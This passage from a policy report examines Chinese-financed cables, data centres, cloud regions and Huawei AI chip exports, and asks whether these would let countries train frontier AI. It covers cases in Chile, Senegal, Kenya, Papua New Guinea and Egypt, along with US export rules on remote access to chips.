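Chile's government proposed a cable from Valparaíso to Shanghai in January 2016 but dropped the plan after the American secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, visited in April 2019, according to Responsible Statecraft. On January 27, 2026, Chile's transport and telecommunications minister signed a decree allowing China Mobile to install and operate a new cable. The government annulled the decree 48 hours later, citing technical errors. On February 20 the United States imposed visa restrictions on the minister and two other officials, as MercoPress reported in *Chile* (2026). Gabriel Boric, then Chile's president, later said he had ordered the annulment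 because of American threats of long-term consequences, according to *Chile turned to China for an undersea cable. The U.S. said no* (Ortiz-Freuler, 2026).

The American ambassador has since declared the project over, but Chile has not rejected it. Vargas (2026) reported in *Chinese Undersea Cable to Chile Still Under Review Despite US Objections* that the government of Boric's successor, José Antonio Kast, said in September that the review was continuing. The telecommunications regulator, the foreign ministry and the armed forces undersecretariat were examining the plan, and the regulator had raised more than seven points about cybersecurity and data protection, according to T13's *Cable chino* (2026). China Mobile reaffirmed its plans in November. Trivelli (2026) complained in *El "cable chino" desde Chile y el puerto peruano de Chancay* that the proposal was still "under study" in early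 December.

Washington could pressure the SeaMeWe-6 consortium because its members had a lot to lose from American sanctions. The Chilean cable had a single Chinese state owner, so the permit was the obvious target, and Washington punished the officials who handled it.

Chile's existing international cables all lead to North America, according to eNCA's *The Chinese cable that could trip up Chile's new leader*. Supporters of the Chinese cable want a route that Washington cannot interrupt or monitor. Google's Humboldt cable, due in 2027, will give Chile a direct link to Australia, but with an American company as a partner. Luciano Ahumada, who heads the school of informatics and telecommunications at Chile's Diego Portales University, argues in the letter *La soberanía de los cables* (2026) that Chile should ask of every cable, whatever its owner's nationality, who controls it physically,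 who runs its systems and which countries' laws apply.

If Chile refuses the cable, China may take it to Peru. That competition would help Beijing if it ever wanted to attach a condition, because Chile would know that a neighbour might accept the same terms. But China also wants the cable as a route that avoids North America, so it would lose something by withdrawing.

### Huawei's share of mobile networks

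A mobile network has base stations, which exchange radio signals with phones, and a core, which routes calls and data. A phone company owns and runs the network. The equipment maker supplies the hardware and software and often helps maintain them.

Chinese companies are much stronger in mobile networks. Huawei has 31 percent of the world market for telecommunications equipment and ZTE has 11 percent, compared with 15 percent for Nokia and 13 percent for Ericsson, according to Chilukuri and Scanlon. These shares include sales in China, so they overstate the Chinese share elsewhere. Still, only 17 countries had fully banned Huawei or ZTE from their 5G networks by 2025, and many governments that restricted Huawei exempted its existing contracts.

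The usual figure is that Huawei built 70 percent of Africa's 4G networks. Gorsky (2026) repeats it in *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity*, calls it an estimate and cites earlier publications, but does not explain how it was calculated. The figure was already circulating in 2019, and African operators have built a lot of 4G since then.

It is also unclear whether the 70 percent measures the share of networks Huawei helped build or the share of equipment it supplied. Suppose a country has four phone companies and three of them buy a third of their base stations from Huawei. Huawei would have helped build 75 percent of the country's networks while supplying perhaps 25 percent of the equipment. The estimate is good evidence that Huawei is a leading supplier in Africa, but it does not show that 70 percent of African 4G equipment comes from Huawei.

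Gorsky thinks the original purchases were rational, because Chinese suppliers built faster and offered financing that Western competitors would not match. But many buyers were private phone companies, so the sales gave Beijing little chance to ask a government for a promise.

### What the connections do for AI

When a person in Nairobi uses an AI model that runs in Virginia, the question travels over a mobile network to a landing station and through undersea cables to a data centre, and the answer returns the same way. Africa has 18 percent of the world's population but less than 1 percent of its data-centre capacity, according to Gorsky, so its use of AI will depend heavily on computers elsewhere.

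Light travels through glass at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a signal would take a tenth of a second to cross the Chile–China Express and another tenth to return. Someone waiting several seconds for a model to write an answer would hardly notice, though the delay could spoil a live voice conversation. The direct cable would not save much time, because the route from Santiago to Hong Kong through Los Angeles is only about 20,600 kilometres, measured in straight lines. Chile would mainly gain extra capacity and a second route in case another cable failed.

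Capacity matters more when a user has to send a lot of data. A hospital sending one terabyte of scans to a model abroad for analysis would need a little over two hours at one gigabit per second, and 22 hours at a tenth of that speed.

New cables can also lower prices by giving phone companies more capacity to choose from, but users may see little of the saving if their country's mobile network is expensive or slow. The location of cables can affect where computing is cheapest. Analysys Mason (2026), a consultancy, warns that delays in landing cables in the United States could erode the cost advantage of running some workloads in American data centres.

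Cables and mobile networks do not add capacity to train models. Trivelli hopes the Chinese cable would attract data centres and AI businesses to Chile. A good connection does make a site more attractive, but someone would still have to pay for the chips, buildings and electricity.

With an international connection, a company in a country with no large data centre can rent a cluster abroad, upload its data, train a model there and download the result. A government that had promised only not to host frontier training could therefore still pay for it in another country. If it had promised not to train frontier models at all, the evidence of a breach would probably be in a foreign cloud company's records, beyond the reach of inspectors in the country that made the promise. But good connections also make such a promise easier to keep, because the country can use advanced models that run abroad.

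## Data centres and cloud services

A government that wants to keep its records and computing within its borders needs data centres, buildings full of servers that store and process data. Chinese companies build and run several kinds abroad. Reports about the Digital Silk Road often count them together, but Beijing has much more control over some than over others.

### Who controls a data centre

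Senegal borrowed from China Exim, had Huawei build a data centre and then took it over. In Indonesia, Alibaba runs a cloud region, a group of data centres from which it rents out storage and computing to paying customers. An AI hall is a building full of accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Contracts vary, but control usually works like this:

| | Government data centre built on a loan | Chinese company's cloud region | AI hall |
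|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the building | The borrowing government | The cloud company, a local partner or a landlord | A government, a company or a joint venture |
| Holder of the administrator passwords | The government's engineers, if the contractor gives up its access at handover | The cloud company; customers control only their own accounts | Whoever operates the hall |
| Supplier of updates | Huawei and other equipment makers | The cloud company | The chip maker and other suppliers |
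| Who can switch it off | The government | The cloud company, for one customer or all of them; the host government can also close the site | The owner or operator |

Anyone with the administrator passwords can copy or delete data and lock other users out. A ministry that rents from Alibaba can encrypt its files with keys that Alibaba does not hold. The company's staff then cannot read the files, but they can still close the account.

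Withholding updates takes effect more slowly than cutting off a cloud service. If Huawei stopped supporting a government data centre, the servers would keep running, but over the following months and years security flaws would go unfixed, licences would expire and worn-out parts would become hard to replace. Alibaba could cut off a ministry's cloud service within minutes. Chilukuri and Scanlon warn that Chinese cloud companies have little legal recourse if Beijing makes demands of them.

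Beijing could therefore enforce a promise of restraint much faster through a cloud region than through a finished government data centre, but a government that only hosts a cloud region may not have made such a promise.

### Senegal's data centre at Diamniadio

According to AidData's *China Eximbank provides RMB 530 million government concessional loan*, China Exim lent RMB 530 million on concessional terms in November 2015 for the third phase of Senegal's government network. Huawei laid 2,565 kilometres of fibre-optic cable and built a data centre in Diamniadio, a new city about 40 kilometres from the capital, Dakar. China Exim had also financed the first two phases, in 2007 and 2012, and Huawei had worked on both.

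The cost of the data centre is unclear. *China promotes 'digital silk road' as solution to Africa's data needs* (Nyabiage) gives $79 million for the centre, while *Chinese Huawei Group and the Building of Senegalese Digital Grammar* (Niang, 2025) gives $85 million for the whole network project. The loan was worth about $83 million when Senegal signed it, so both figures probably refer to the same money, and the centre alone would have cost less. The $150 million in the South China Morning Post's *African nations continue to put trust in Huawei for data management* doesn't match either figure.

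Macky Sall, then Senegal's president, opened the centre in June 2021 and ordered state bodies to move their data there from servers abroad. Cheikh Bakhoum led the construction and headed the state company that runs the centre. In the University of Oxford interview *Cheikh Bakhoum, Sénégal Numérique*, he says that all the engineers operating it are Senegalese and that the state also uses American products, including Microsoft's for government email. Bakhoum had reason to present his own project well. If he is right, Senegal controls the daily running of the centre, though it still needs Huawei to update and repair the Huawei equipment.

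Senegal has since added a second Chinese supplier. It signed an agreement with Alibaba in July 2025 and received a new cloud in March 2026, according to *Senegal Launches National Cloud Infrastructure to Power 2026 Summer Youth Olympics* (Onyeagoro, 2026). The cloud uses Apsara Stack, Alibaba software that lets a customer run a cloud in its own data centre. It handled tickets and results for the Youth Olympics in Dakar that autumn. *Sénégal* (allAfrica, 2026) reports that the state company, now called SENUM, plans to turn it into a national cloud for public services. The partnership includes training for 200 cloud engineers. One of the Games' organisers called the cloud one of the most powerful in Africa, but gave no figure for its capacity.

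SENUM calls this "sovereign" hosting. A state operator will keep the data in a state building in Senegal. But SENUM will depend on Alibaba for new versions of the software, and Alibaba could withhold them.

Senegal's national data centre has not brought all of the country's data back from abroad. In August 2026, five years after Sall's order, allAfrica reported that members of parliament had complained that the state still entrusted sensitive data, including citizens' blood groups, to foreign companies. One of them, Fama Ba, also pointed to recent cyberattacks on the agencies responsible for civil records, taxes and public accounts.

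Diamniadio also has an unfinished data centre, in a technology park backed by the African Development Bank. The park was supposed to take five years and has taken more than ten. In November 2026 the bank found that nobody could confirm the delivery of any computer equipment for the data centre, according to Seneweb's *Diamniadio : la BAD fâchée par le projet de Parc des technologies numériques* (2026). This is only one comparison, but it helps explain why a government might prefer a Chinese contractor that brings a loan and delivers a working building.

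### Kenya's data centre at Konza

The Kenyan project that China Exim financed is in Konza, a planned technology city southeast of Nairobi. Kenya's information ministry and Huawei conceived the project together, according to Data Center Dynamics. Huawei signed the contract in June 2017, almost two years before Kenya signed the loan. This fits Wu's finding that contractors often get involved long before financing is in place.

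Kenya signed the loan, then worth about $180 million, on generous terms in April 2019. AidData's *China Eximbank provides RMB 1.225 billion government concessional loan* lists 2 percent interest, a seven-year grace period and final repayment in 2038. AidData puts the grant element at 56 percent, which matches a discount rate of 10 percent. At the OECD's 7 percent discount rate for lower-middle-income countries, it would be about 41 percent.

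Huawei completed the first phase of the data centre in July 2020. By June 2022, when the whole project was due to end, Kenya owed RMB 602 million, just under half of the full loan. China Exim could therefore still have withheld about half the money if Beijing had wanted something from Kenya, but the Kenyan government already had a working data centre.

Kenya's auditor-general, Nancy Gathungu, questioned 4.4 billion shillings that the Chinese lender had paid directly to Huawei. The lender could not produce documents to support the payments, according to Mwanaspoti's *Audit flags Sh4.4bn Konza smart city job payment*. Direct payment stops Kenyan officials from diverting the money, but it leaves taxpayers owing money for work that the auditor cannot verify.

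Techweez (2021) reported that the data centre would store 1.6 petabytes and be the largest in East Africa. That is a modest amount of storage, equal to 80 hard drives of 20 terabytes each. Techweez (2024) reports that the centre has since gained Tier 3 certification, which requires enough spare power and cooling for engineers to do maintenance without shutting the centre down.

Konza now needs more money. The government set aside 3.1 billion shillings in 2025–26 for smart cities and the existing data centre, which covers upkeep and small improvements. In December 2025 Kenya's public-private partnership unit advanced a plan for a private investor to expand, own and run the centre for a fixed period before returning it to the state, according to TechTrends KE's *Konza's Data Centre Was Built for the State*. Finding an investor may be difficult, since Konza has struggled to attract the global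 investment it was meant to attract (Techweez, 2026). If the plan succeeds, a private company could own the data centre while Kenya is still paying China Exim for it.

Kenya has also turned to an American supplier. In August 2026 the authority in charge of Konza signed an agreement with Amazon that includes an on-site "Outpost", a rack of Amazon's own equipment that Amazon installs at a customer's site and manages remotely (Whitehead, 2026, *Konza's Technopolis Authority Signs AWS Agreement*). The authority signed despite the Chinese loan and Huawei's contacts in the Kenyan government. The Office of the Auditor-General's *Report of the Auditor-General on Konza Technopolis Development Authority* (2026) shows that John Tanui, the top official for information technology in 2025, had run the Konza authority for more than seven years and had been a deputy head of Huawei's Kenyan business before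 that.

### Papua New Guinea's failed data centre

In December 2010 China Exim lent Papua New Guinea RMB 359 million, or $53 million, for a data centre in Port Moresby and a network connecting 47 government sites. The government expected the system to cut its annual telecommunications and internet bill from 160 million kina to 40 million. Huawei and the state phone company, Telikom, built the first phase between 2011 and 2014.

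The centre did not start operating until 2018, and most agencies never moved their data there, according to *Understanding the Regulatory Environment for ICT Infrastructure in Papua New Guinea* (Budiman and Nidhal, 2024). Internet providers that hosted government websites opposed the move because they stood to lose business. Software licences expired, and nobody replaced the worn-out backup batteries. In 2020 the government's technology department acknowledged that the project could be considered a "failed investment".

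In August 2020 the Australian Financial Review published the findings of a security review of Papua New Guinea's Chinese-built data centre. The country's National Cyber Security Centre commissioned the review and the Australian government paid for it, according to RNZ's *Chinese-built data centre in PNG exposed weakness* (2020). The NZ Herald reports that Huawei had left the core switches, which direct traffic inside the centre, outside the firewalls, so the security settings would not detect someone connecting remotely. It also reports that the firewalls had reached the end of their supported life in 2016, two years before the centre opened. The review concluded that intercepting data would be easy. Huawei replied that the project met industry standards and the customer's requirements.

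The review is good evidence that the centre was insecure, but weaker evidence that Huawei made it so on purpose. The firewalls went out of date while the centre stood idle. Careless design could explain why the switches were outside the firewalls, though delay cannot. Australia also had a stake in the question because it had already barred Huawei from its 5G networks. As the NZ Herald points out, there was probably little to spy on in a data centre that hardly anyone used.

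Australia refused to pay for an upgrade to Papua New Guinea's data centre because it thought the centre needed a complete rebuild. Papua New Guinea was left with a $53 million debt to China, according to Griffith University's *PNG, tech, and the modern cargo cult*. In March 2026 Telikom launched another data centre, this time for "sovereign" AI. Telikom's chief executive, Amos Tepi, said that the country had kept its data offshore for many years (Vela, 2026, *PNG Launches Sovereign AI Data Centre to Boost Digital Independence*).

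Beijing could not have used the Port Moresby centre to put much pressure on Papua New Guinea. Huawei could have threatened to stop supporting it, but the government was barely using it and had already let the licences lapse. The debt would have given Beijing more to bargain with.

### Chinese cloud regions abroad

American companies hold 70 percent of the world cloud market, according to Chilukuri and Scanlon. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had more than 60 percent in 2024, compared with 6 percent for Alibaba and Tencent combined. These figures include domestic sales, and Alibaba and Tencent do most of their cloud business in China, so their share of the market outside China must be even smaller.

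Chinese companies are nevertheless present in many of the countries that Beijing wants to influence. Chilukuri and Scanlon mapped cloud regions in four large emerging markets in October 2025, including some that companies had announced but not yet opened:

| Country | Huawei | Alibaba | Tencent | American companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Yes | No | Yes | Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle |
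| Indonesia | Yes | Yes | Yes | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle |
| Kenya | No | No | No | Microsoft, Oracle |
| Saudi Arabia | Yes | Yes | Yes | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle |

Microsoft's Kenyan cloud region was part of a since-cancelled project with the Emirati company G42. Huawei has no cloud region of its own in Kenya, though it built the government's data centre at Konza. In Saudi Arabia, Huawei and Alibaba both work with local partners, which may give Saudi companies some control over the sites.

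Chinese companies are strongest in Southeast Asia. Chilukuri and Scanlon say these companies run all the active cloud regions in Thailand and the Philippines and most of those in Indonesia and Singapore. The Thai figure was already out of date, because Amazon had opened a region there in January 2025. The Indonesian claim also seems inconsistent with their own map, which shows four American companies and three Chinese ones. Chilukuri and Scanlon may have counted sites differently or left out those that had not opened.

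An Indonesian ministry that fell out with Alibaba could therefore move to Amazon or Google, though the move might be slow and expensive. Beijing would have more leverage where there are fewer suppliers. Chilukuri and Scanlon note that Chinese companies have been willing to enter markets that others neglect, such as Nigeria, and to serve smaller cities. Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, point to Huawei's plan to invest $430 million in African data centres and to Alibaba's cloud services in South Africa. They worry that African regulators will struggle to manage the risks if Chinese companies come to dominate the cloud.

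### Why most of these buildings cannot train frontier AI

A data centre's power capacity is a good guide to how much computing it can do. In late 2025, iXAfrica had 2.25 megawatts in service in Nairobi, according to Citizen Digital's *iXAfrica to expand Nairobi data centre capacity by 20MW after RMB financing*. The phone company Airtel is building a 44-megawatt site nearby, according to Data Centre Magazine's *Airtel Starts Work on 44MW East Africa Data Centre Hub*. Airtel says the site will have roughly ten times the capacity of any existing data centre in the region, according to Telecompaper's *Airtel Kenya pushes Nxtra data centre launch in Tatu City*. If so, no data centre now operating in East Africa, including Konza, has much more than 4.4 megawatts.

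Many of the data centres are probably smaller. Nyabiage cites an estimate that Africa needs 700 new data centres totalling 1,000 megawatts, an average of about 1.4 megawatts each.

The United Arab Emirates, by contrast, plans a 5,000-megawatt AI campus, more than 1,100 times the likely maximum for Konza. That campus would be exceptionally large, but even a single training cluster needs far more power than Konza could supply. An AI chip draws very roughly 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment. A 4.4-megawatt data centre could therefore run about 3,000 chips if it did nothing else. Leading AI companies train models on clusters of 100,000 chips or more, which would need about 150 megawatts. A training run that took three months on 100,000 chips would take more than eight years on 3,000, and by then the model would be far behind the frontier.

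A government could not simply swap its old servers for AI chips. A rack of ordinary servers typically draws several kilowatts, while a rack of the newest AI chips can draw more than 100. The government would need new power and cooling systems, and probably a new building.

Kenya would therefore give up nothing by promising not to train frontier AI at Konza.

The promise would mean more from Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates, which Chilukuri and Scanlon call exceptions among emerging markets because they have the means to train their own models. Both have turned mainly to American companies for large AI sites. As of October 2025, Chilukuri and Scanlon knew of no Chinese project abroad on a similar scale. The first reported attempt at Chinese-built AI infrastructure overseas was in Malaysia, where a deputy minister announced that the country would install 3,000 Huawei AI chips. The deputy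 minister later retracted the statement, and the government disavowed the project.

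## Chinese AI chips and models abroad

China was exporting AI well before Huawei had AI chips to sell. Its state lenders financed facial-recognition cameras, software that helps doctors read scans, and the data centres and cables that support them. Since 2025 Huawei has also tried to sell AI chips abroad, and Chinese companies have published models that anyone can download. Governments can use these products for many purposes, but training frontier AI would take far more chips than Huawei has offered any foreign buyer.

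### The RAND–AidData count

RAND, an American research organisation, worked with AidData to count China's early AI export projects. *China's AI Exports Database (CAIED)* (Bouey, Hu and colleagues, 2023) lists 155 of them between 2000 and 2017, worth $4.5 billion in total, or an average of about $29 million each.

The researchers used data-mining tools to search AidData's records of Chinese development finance in low- and middle-income countries for projects that used AI or prepared for its use. They sorted these projects into "AI applications", such as facial recognition, and "AI infrastructure", which includes anything critical to AI applications and any tool that would let a country adopt them later.

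That is broad enough to include projects with no AI in them. Chinese-financed AI exports grew fivefold between 2005 and 2011, and Solomon (2023), in *AidData and RAND release new dataset, report on China's AI exports*, attributes the early growth to data centres and fibre-optic cables. Exports doubled again between 2012 and 2017 and included more facial recognition, speech recognition and medical diagnosis. A data centre from 2008 could therefore count as an AI export even if it only stored tax records, so the $4.5 billion probably overstates what Chinese lenders spent on AI itself. Even that sum is small, at $250 million a year, compared with China's total development finance, which averaged $85 billion a year in the Belt and Road era.

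The number of countries is uncertain. Bouey and colleagues give 65, but Solomon's announcement, published the same day, gives 51. Neither explains the difference. RAND's *China's AI Exports* (2023) gives "over 60", which fits the higher figure.

Many of the projects were "safe city" or "smart city" systems, like the cameras and video-analysis software that Ghana bought on credit from China Exim. Others provided online government services, communications or medical imaging. Solomon notes that most of the recipient countries were not liberal democracies. But few low- and middle-income countries are liberal democracies, so this does not show that Chinese lenders preferred autocracies.

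Most countries that received Chinese AI projects had no robust data protection law at the end of 2017, but countries with such laws received a much larger share of the AI projects than of China's other projects. Solomon suggests that countries with more experience of AI may be more likely both to pass these laws and to import AI, whether from China or elsewhere. Officials and medical staff in the recipient countries generally approved of the projects. The public was more negative and doubted that governments could use the technology well and keep the data safe.

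The count ends in 2017, before governments began asking for large language models and the chips to run them, although AidData's general records now run to 2023. It also leaves out commercial sales that no Chinese state body financed. The count is good evidence that Beijing has long been willing to pay for other governments to use AI, but it has little bearing on whether Beijing would pay for them to train it.

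### Huawei's search for foreign buyers

Huawei's Ascend AI chips compete with those of Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market. In 2025 Huawei contacted possible buyers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand. According to Digital Watch's *Huawei challenges Nvidia in global AI chip market*, Huawei offered them the 910B, an older model, in quantities in the low thousands, but had not completed a sale.

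The disavowed Malaysian project would have combined Huawei's hardware with models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, making Malaysia the first country outside China to use the combination. The project's promoters stressed that the data would stay in Malaysia and that Malaysians would manage the system, which they said would protect the country's "AI sovereignty". Wccftech, a technology news site, reported the deployment as fact and added that Malaysia might be violating American export controls. Because the government disavowed the project so soon after it was announced, later reports of exports of Huawei's Ascend chips are best treated with caution until the chips are installed.

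Huawei kept trying to place its AI chips abroad in 2026. In June its head of cloud services for Latin America, Mark Chen, said the company was considering Ascend chips for the region (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*). In August Huawei made its most specific offer so far, a bid to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government within 12 months. The bid included 2,008 chips, 1,408 of them for training (The Next Web, *Huawei bid to build Egypt’s AI data centres, and Washington is scrambling*). The other 600, for two inference clusters, would be either new 950-series chips or old 910Bs (Channel Insider, 2026, *Huawei Bids for Egypt AI Data Center as US Weighs Counteroffer*). The American government began assembling a competing bid.

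Reports from September differ on Huawei's plans to sell AI chips abroad. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reported that Huawei was exploring Malaysia and Egypt as markets. Four days later, Shilov's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (2026) reported that the company had put its foreign sales on hold. Both could be true, because a company that has postponed general sales abroad can still supply 2,000 chips to a government it particularly wants as a customer.

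### What Egypt could train on 1,408 chips

The usual measure of a training run is the total number of calculations that the chips perform:

training compute = chips × operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Huawei designed one chip of the 950 series, the 950DT, partly for training. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* gives its rated speed as one petaflop, or 10¹⁵ operations per second, using numbers stored in 8 bits. Chips fall well short of their rated speed in training, because they spend much of the time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Utilisation is the share of the rated speed that they achieve, and 35 percent is a reasonable assumption. Ninety days contain 7,776,000 seconds, so Egypt could perform

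1,408 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations.

Press reports of the bid mention only "950-series" chips, so Huawei may have offered the 950PR, a sister chip for inference and recommendation systems. It has the same rated speed, but its memory is less than half as fast, which would probably lower the utilisation. Chips typically work at about half their 8-bit speed with 16-bit numbers, so a run using only 16-bit numbers would total about 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations. Even if the chips somehow worked at their full 8-bit speed without a pause, the total would be only 1.1 × 10²⁵.

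With 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations, Egypt could train a useful model. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), so this would be enough to train a model with 70 billion parameters on about 9 trillion tokens. Such a model might be good at Arabic and at government work.

It would not be a frontier model. OpenAI probably used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023, and the Egyptian cluster would need more than 15 months to perform that many. Better methods now let developers build a much better model with the same compute than they could in 2023, but the leading companies benefit from those methods too.

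A US rule from January 2025 would have set a higher threshold, restricting exports of the most advanced closed models starting at 10²⁶ training operations, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The US government never enforced the rule, but the number is a convenient reference point.

The research group Epoch AI has estimated the capacity of two sites that make the gap clearer. One is Huawei's own data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, which is among the largest in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts its speed at 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations per second, also with 8-bit numbers. The other is Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceX and is the largest AI data centre in the world. It has about 14 times as much compute as Horinger, according to Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*. With the same 35 percent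 utilisation at every site, the comparison is:

| | Operations per second | Operations in 90 days | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training cluster in Huawei's Egyptian bid | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 6.4 years |
| Huawei's Horinger site | 1.6 × 10²⁰ | 4.4 × 10²⁶ | 3 weeks |
| SpaceX's Colossus 2 | 2.2 × 10²¹ | 6 × 10²⁷ | 1.5 days |

The figures for Horinger and Colossus 2 show what each site could do if all of it were used to train one model for three months. Companies usually divide a site between training, experiments and customers, so their largest actual runs are probably smaller. Cottier and Bye's estimate for Horinger is also uncertain by a factor of about two in either direction. Neither adjustment would come close to eliminating the more than hundredfold gap between Horinger and the Egyptian cluster.

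The gap would probably widen while Huawei was building. Emberson calculates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that continued through the 12 months of construction, the Egyptian chips' share of the world's compute on opening day would be less than a third of what it would have been when Egypt signed the contract.

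### Huawei's limited supply

Epoch AI's figures for a building under construction at Horinger imply a cost of about $67,000 for each 950DT, including its share of the building. At that price, the 1,408 training chips would cost about $94 million, less than China Exim lent Kenya for the Konza data centre and related projects. They would draw about 2.5 megawatts, which a fairly small data centre could supply. The price in Egypt could be quite different, but a Chinese policy bank could afford a cluster of this size.

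Chips are harder to find than money. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) multiply the performance of each company's chips by the number it makes, and find that Huawei produces about one twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia. American export controls limit Huawei's access to the manufacturing equipment and other technology it would need to catch up, and Somala and Bye think it is unlikely to do so by 2030.

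The Council on Foreign Relations estimates an even larger gap. It says Huawei would still make less than half as much as Nvidia in 2027 if it increased its production a hundredfold. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's ratio of 25 to 1, even allowing for Nvidia's growth. On either estimate, Huawei has far fewer chips than Chinese companies want.

Cottier and Bye show how much of the supply one large site can take. They used satellite images to identify the cooling equipment on Horinger's roofs, then calculated how much heat it could remove and therefore how much power the computers inside could use. From this and Huawei's chip sales, they estimated that the site had about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 910Bs in operation. Together these are equivalent to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that researchers use as a unit of compute. Huawei had sold about 907,000 910Cs by the end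 of March 2026, and Horinger had taken around 11 percent of the stock available for installation by August.

Huawei could therefore fill the Egyptian order with a few days' production. But to equip a site the size of Horinger for a foreign government, it would have to withhold more than 100,000 chips from customers at home.

Those customers are already competing for chips. When DeepSeek released V4, a model it had optimised for Huawei's processors, in April 2026, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba all approached Huawei about new orders, according to Capacity's *DeepSeek V4 triggers scramble for Huawei AI chips* (2026). The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips, 36 times as many as Huawei offered Egypt for training. Cunningham set out to test Meituan's claim in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*.

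The AI company Z.ai has reportedly finished a one-gigawatt data centre that uses only Chinese chips, and has switched on part of it (James 2026, *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*). To use a full gigawatt, the data centre would need about 660,000 chips if each used about 1.5 kilowatts, as at Horinger. That is over 40 percent of all the 910Bs and 910Cs that Huawei had sold by March. Cottier and Bye searched widely for Chinese sites and found only two others likely to match Horinger. Unless they missed Z.ai's data centre, most of it is probably still empty.

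China appears to have the buildings and electricity to use many more AI chips than it has. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China, against 56 in the United States. These figures cover ordinary data centres as well as AI sites.

A policy-bank loan costs China relatively little if the borrower repays it, but sending chips abroad would leave Chinese AI companies with fewer for as long as the shortage lasts. A request for a few thousand chips would be modest, but a government that asked for 100,000 would be competing with China's own AI industry for them.

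### American chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies

Chinese companies have often relied on American chips outside China. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but a Chinese company could still rent them from a data centre in another country and use them over the internet. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes this as a loophole. Megaspeed, a data-centre operator with an office in Singapore, is one company suspected of profiting from it.

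Chinese policy has encouraged the arrangement. Beijing has told domestic technology companies to limit their Nvidia hardware to overseas operations, Tom's Hardware reports. When Chinese customers order Nvidia H200 chips, however, regulators let them use the chips only inside China, so a company that followed both rules would have almost nowhere to use them.

The US government closed the gap in two steps. In May 2026 it reminded exporters that they need a licence to sell advanced chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary. This had been the law since November 2023, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, but many companies were unsure whether it still applied. The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole* notes that data centres that already had the chips could keep running and servicing them. Chinese companies could also still rent from non-Chinese operators.

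The second step, which dealt with renting chips, took effect on November 19, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Under *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre that remotely supplies "significant volumes of compute" to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The bureau wants to stop these companies from training advanced models on American chips. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for an online shopper.

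The bureau also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where it considers the risk of diversion high, no matter who will use them. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter reports the shipment. Amazon can therefore bring Nvidia chips to its Malaysian data centres without a licence, while a Malaysian company would need one. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter limits on the chips they can buy.

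*US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) gives the threshold for a "significant" amount as 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 16,000, so a data centre would reach the threshold by renting out roughly 750 of them. A 950DT scores 8,000, so the 1,408 chips in the Egyptian bid total 11.3 million. The rule does not set limits for Egypt, but the cluster in the bid, though far too small for frontier training, is about as large as Washington will let a Chinese company rent abroad without a licence.

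Lenders reacted immediately. Faisal relays a Bloomberg report from November 25 that banks and funds had slowed or paused loans to data centres serving ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. Four loans totalling $7.8 billion were delayed, subject to further checks or short of lenders. The largest, at $6.6 billion, was for Bridge Data Centres, whose Malaysian sites serve ByteDance. Citigroup and JPMorgan had added a clause making Bridge responsible for complying with export controls, which could let lenders declare a default if it did not comply. One bank decided against a $372 million loan for Digital Halo, whose Malaysian site serves Alibaba. Five lenders were discussing whether to withdraw from a $480 million loan for Aolani, a Singapore cloud company with business from ByteDance.

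No one had reported a cancelled loan by late November, so the loans may only be delayed. Bankers in Singapore expected lending for AI chips in Southeast Asia to slow by six to twelve months. But S&P, the credit rating agency, thought lenders would remain cautious even if Washington withdrew the rule immediately.

The four loans also show how little of this business Beijing controls. ByteDance and Alibaba are customers of data centres owned by other companies. Those companies borrow from international banks and use American chips. If Beijing promised a partner government that a Chinese company would bring a large AI site to its country, Washington could block the chips, and the banks might withdraw even before that. Beijing could use Huawei's chips instead, but it is short of them.

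### Models that anyone can download

Models are much easier to export than chips. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes Qwen, release many of their models as open-weight, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them. Everlyn and colleagues describe GLM 5.3 from Z.ai and Kimi K3 as the latest in a series of striking Chinese open-weight releases.

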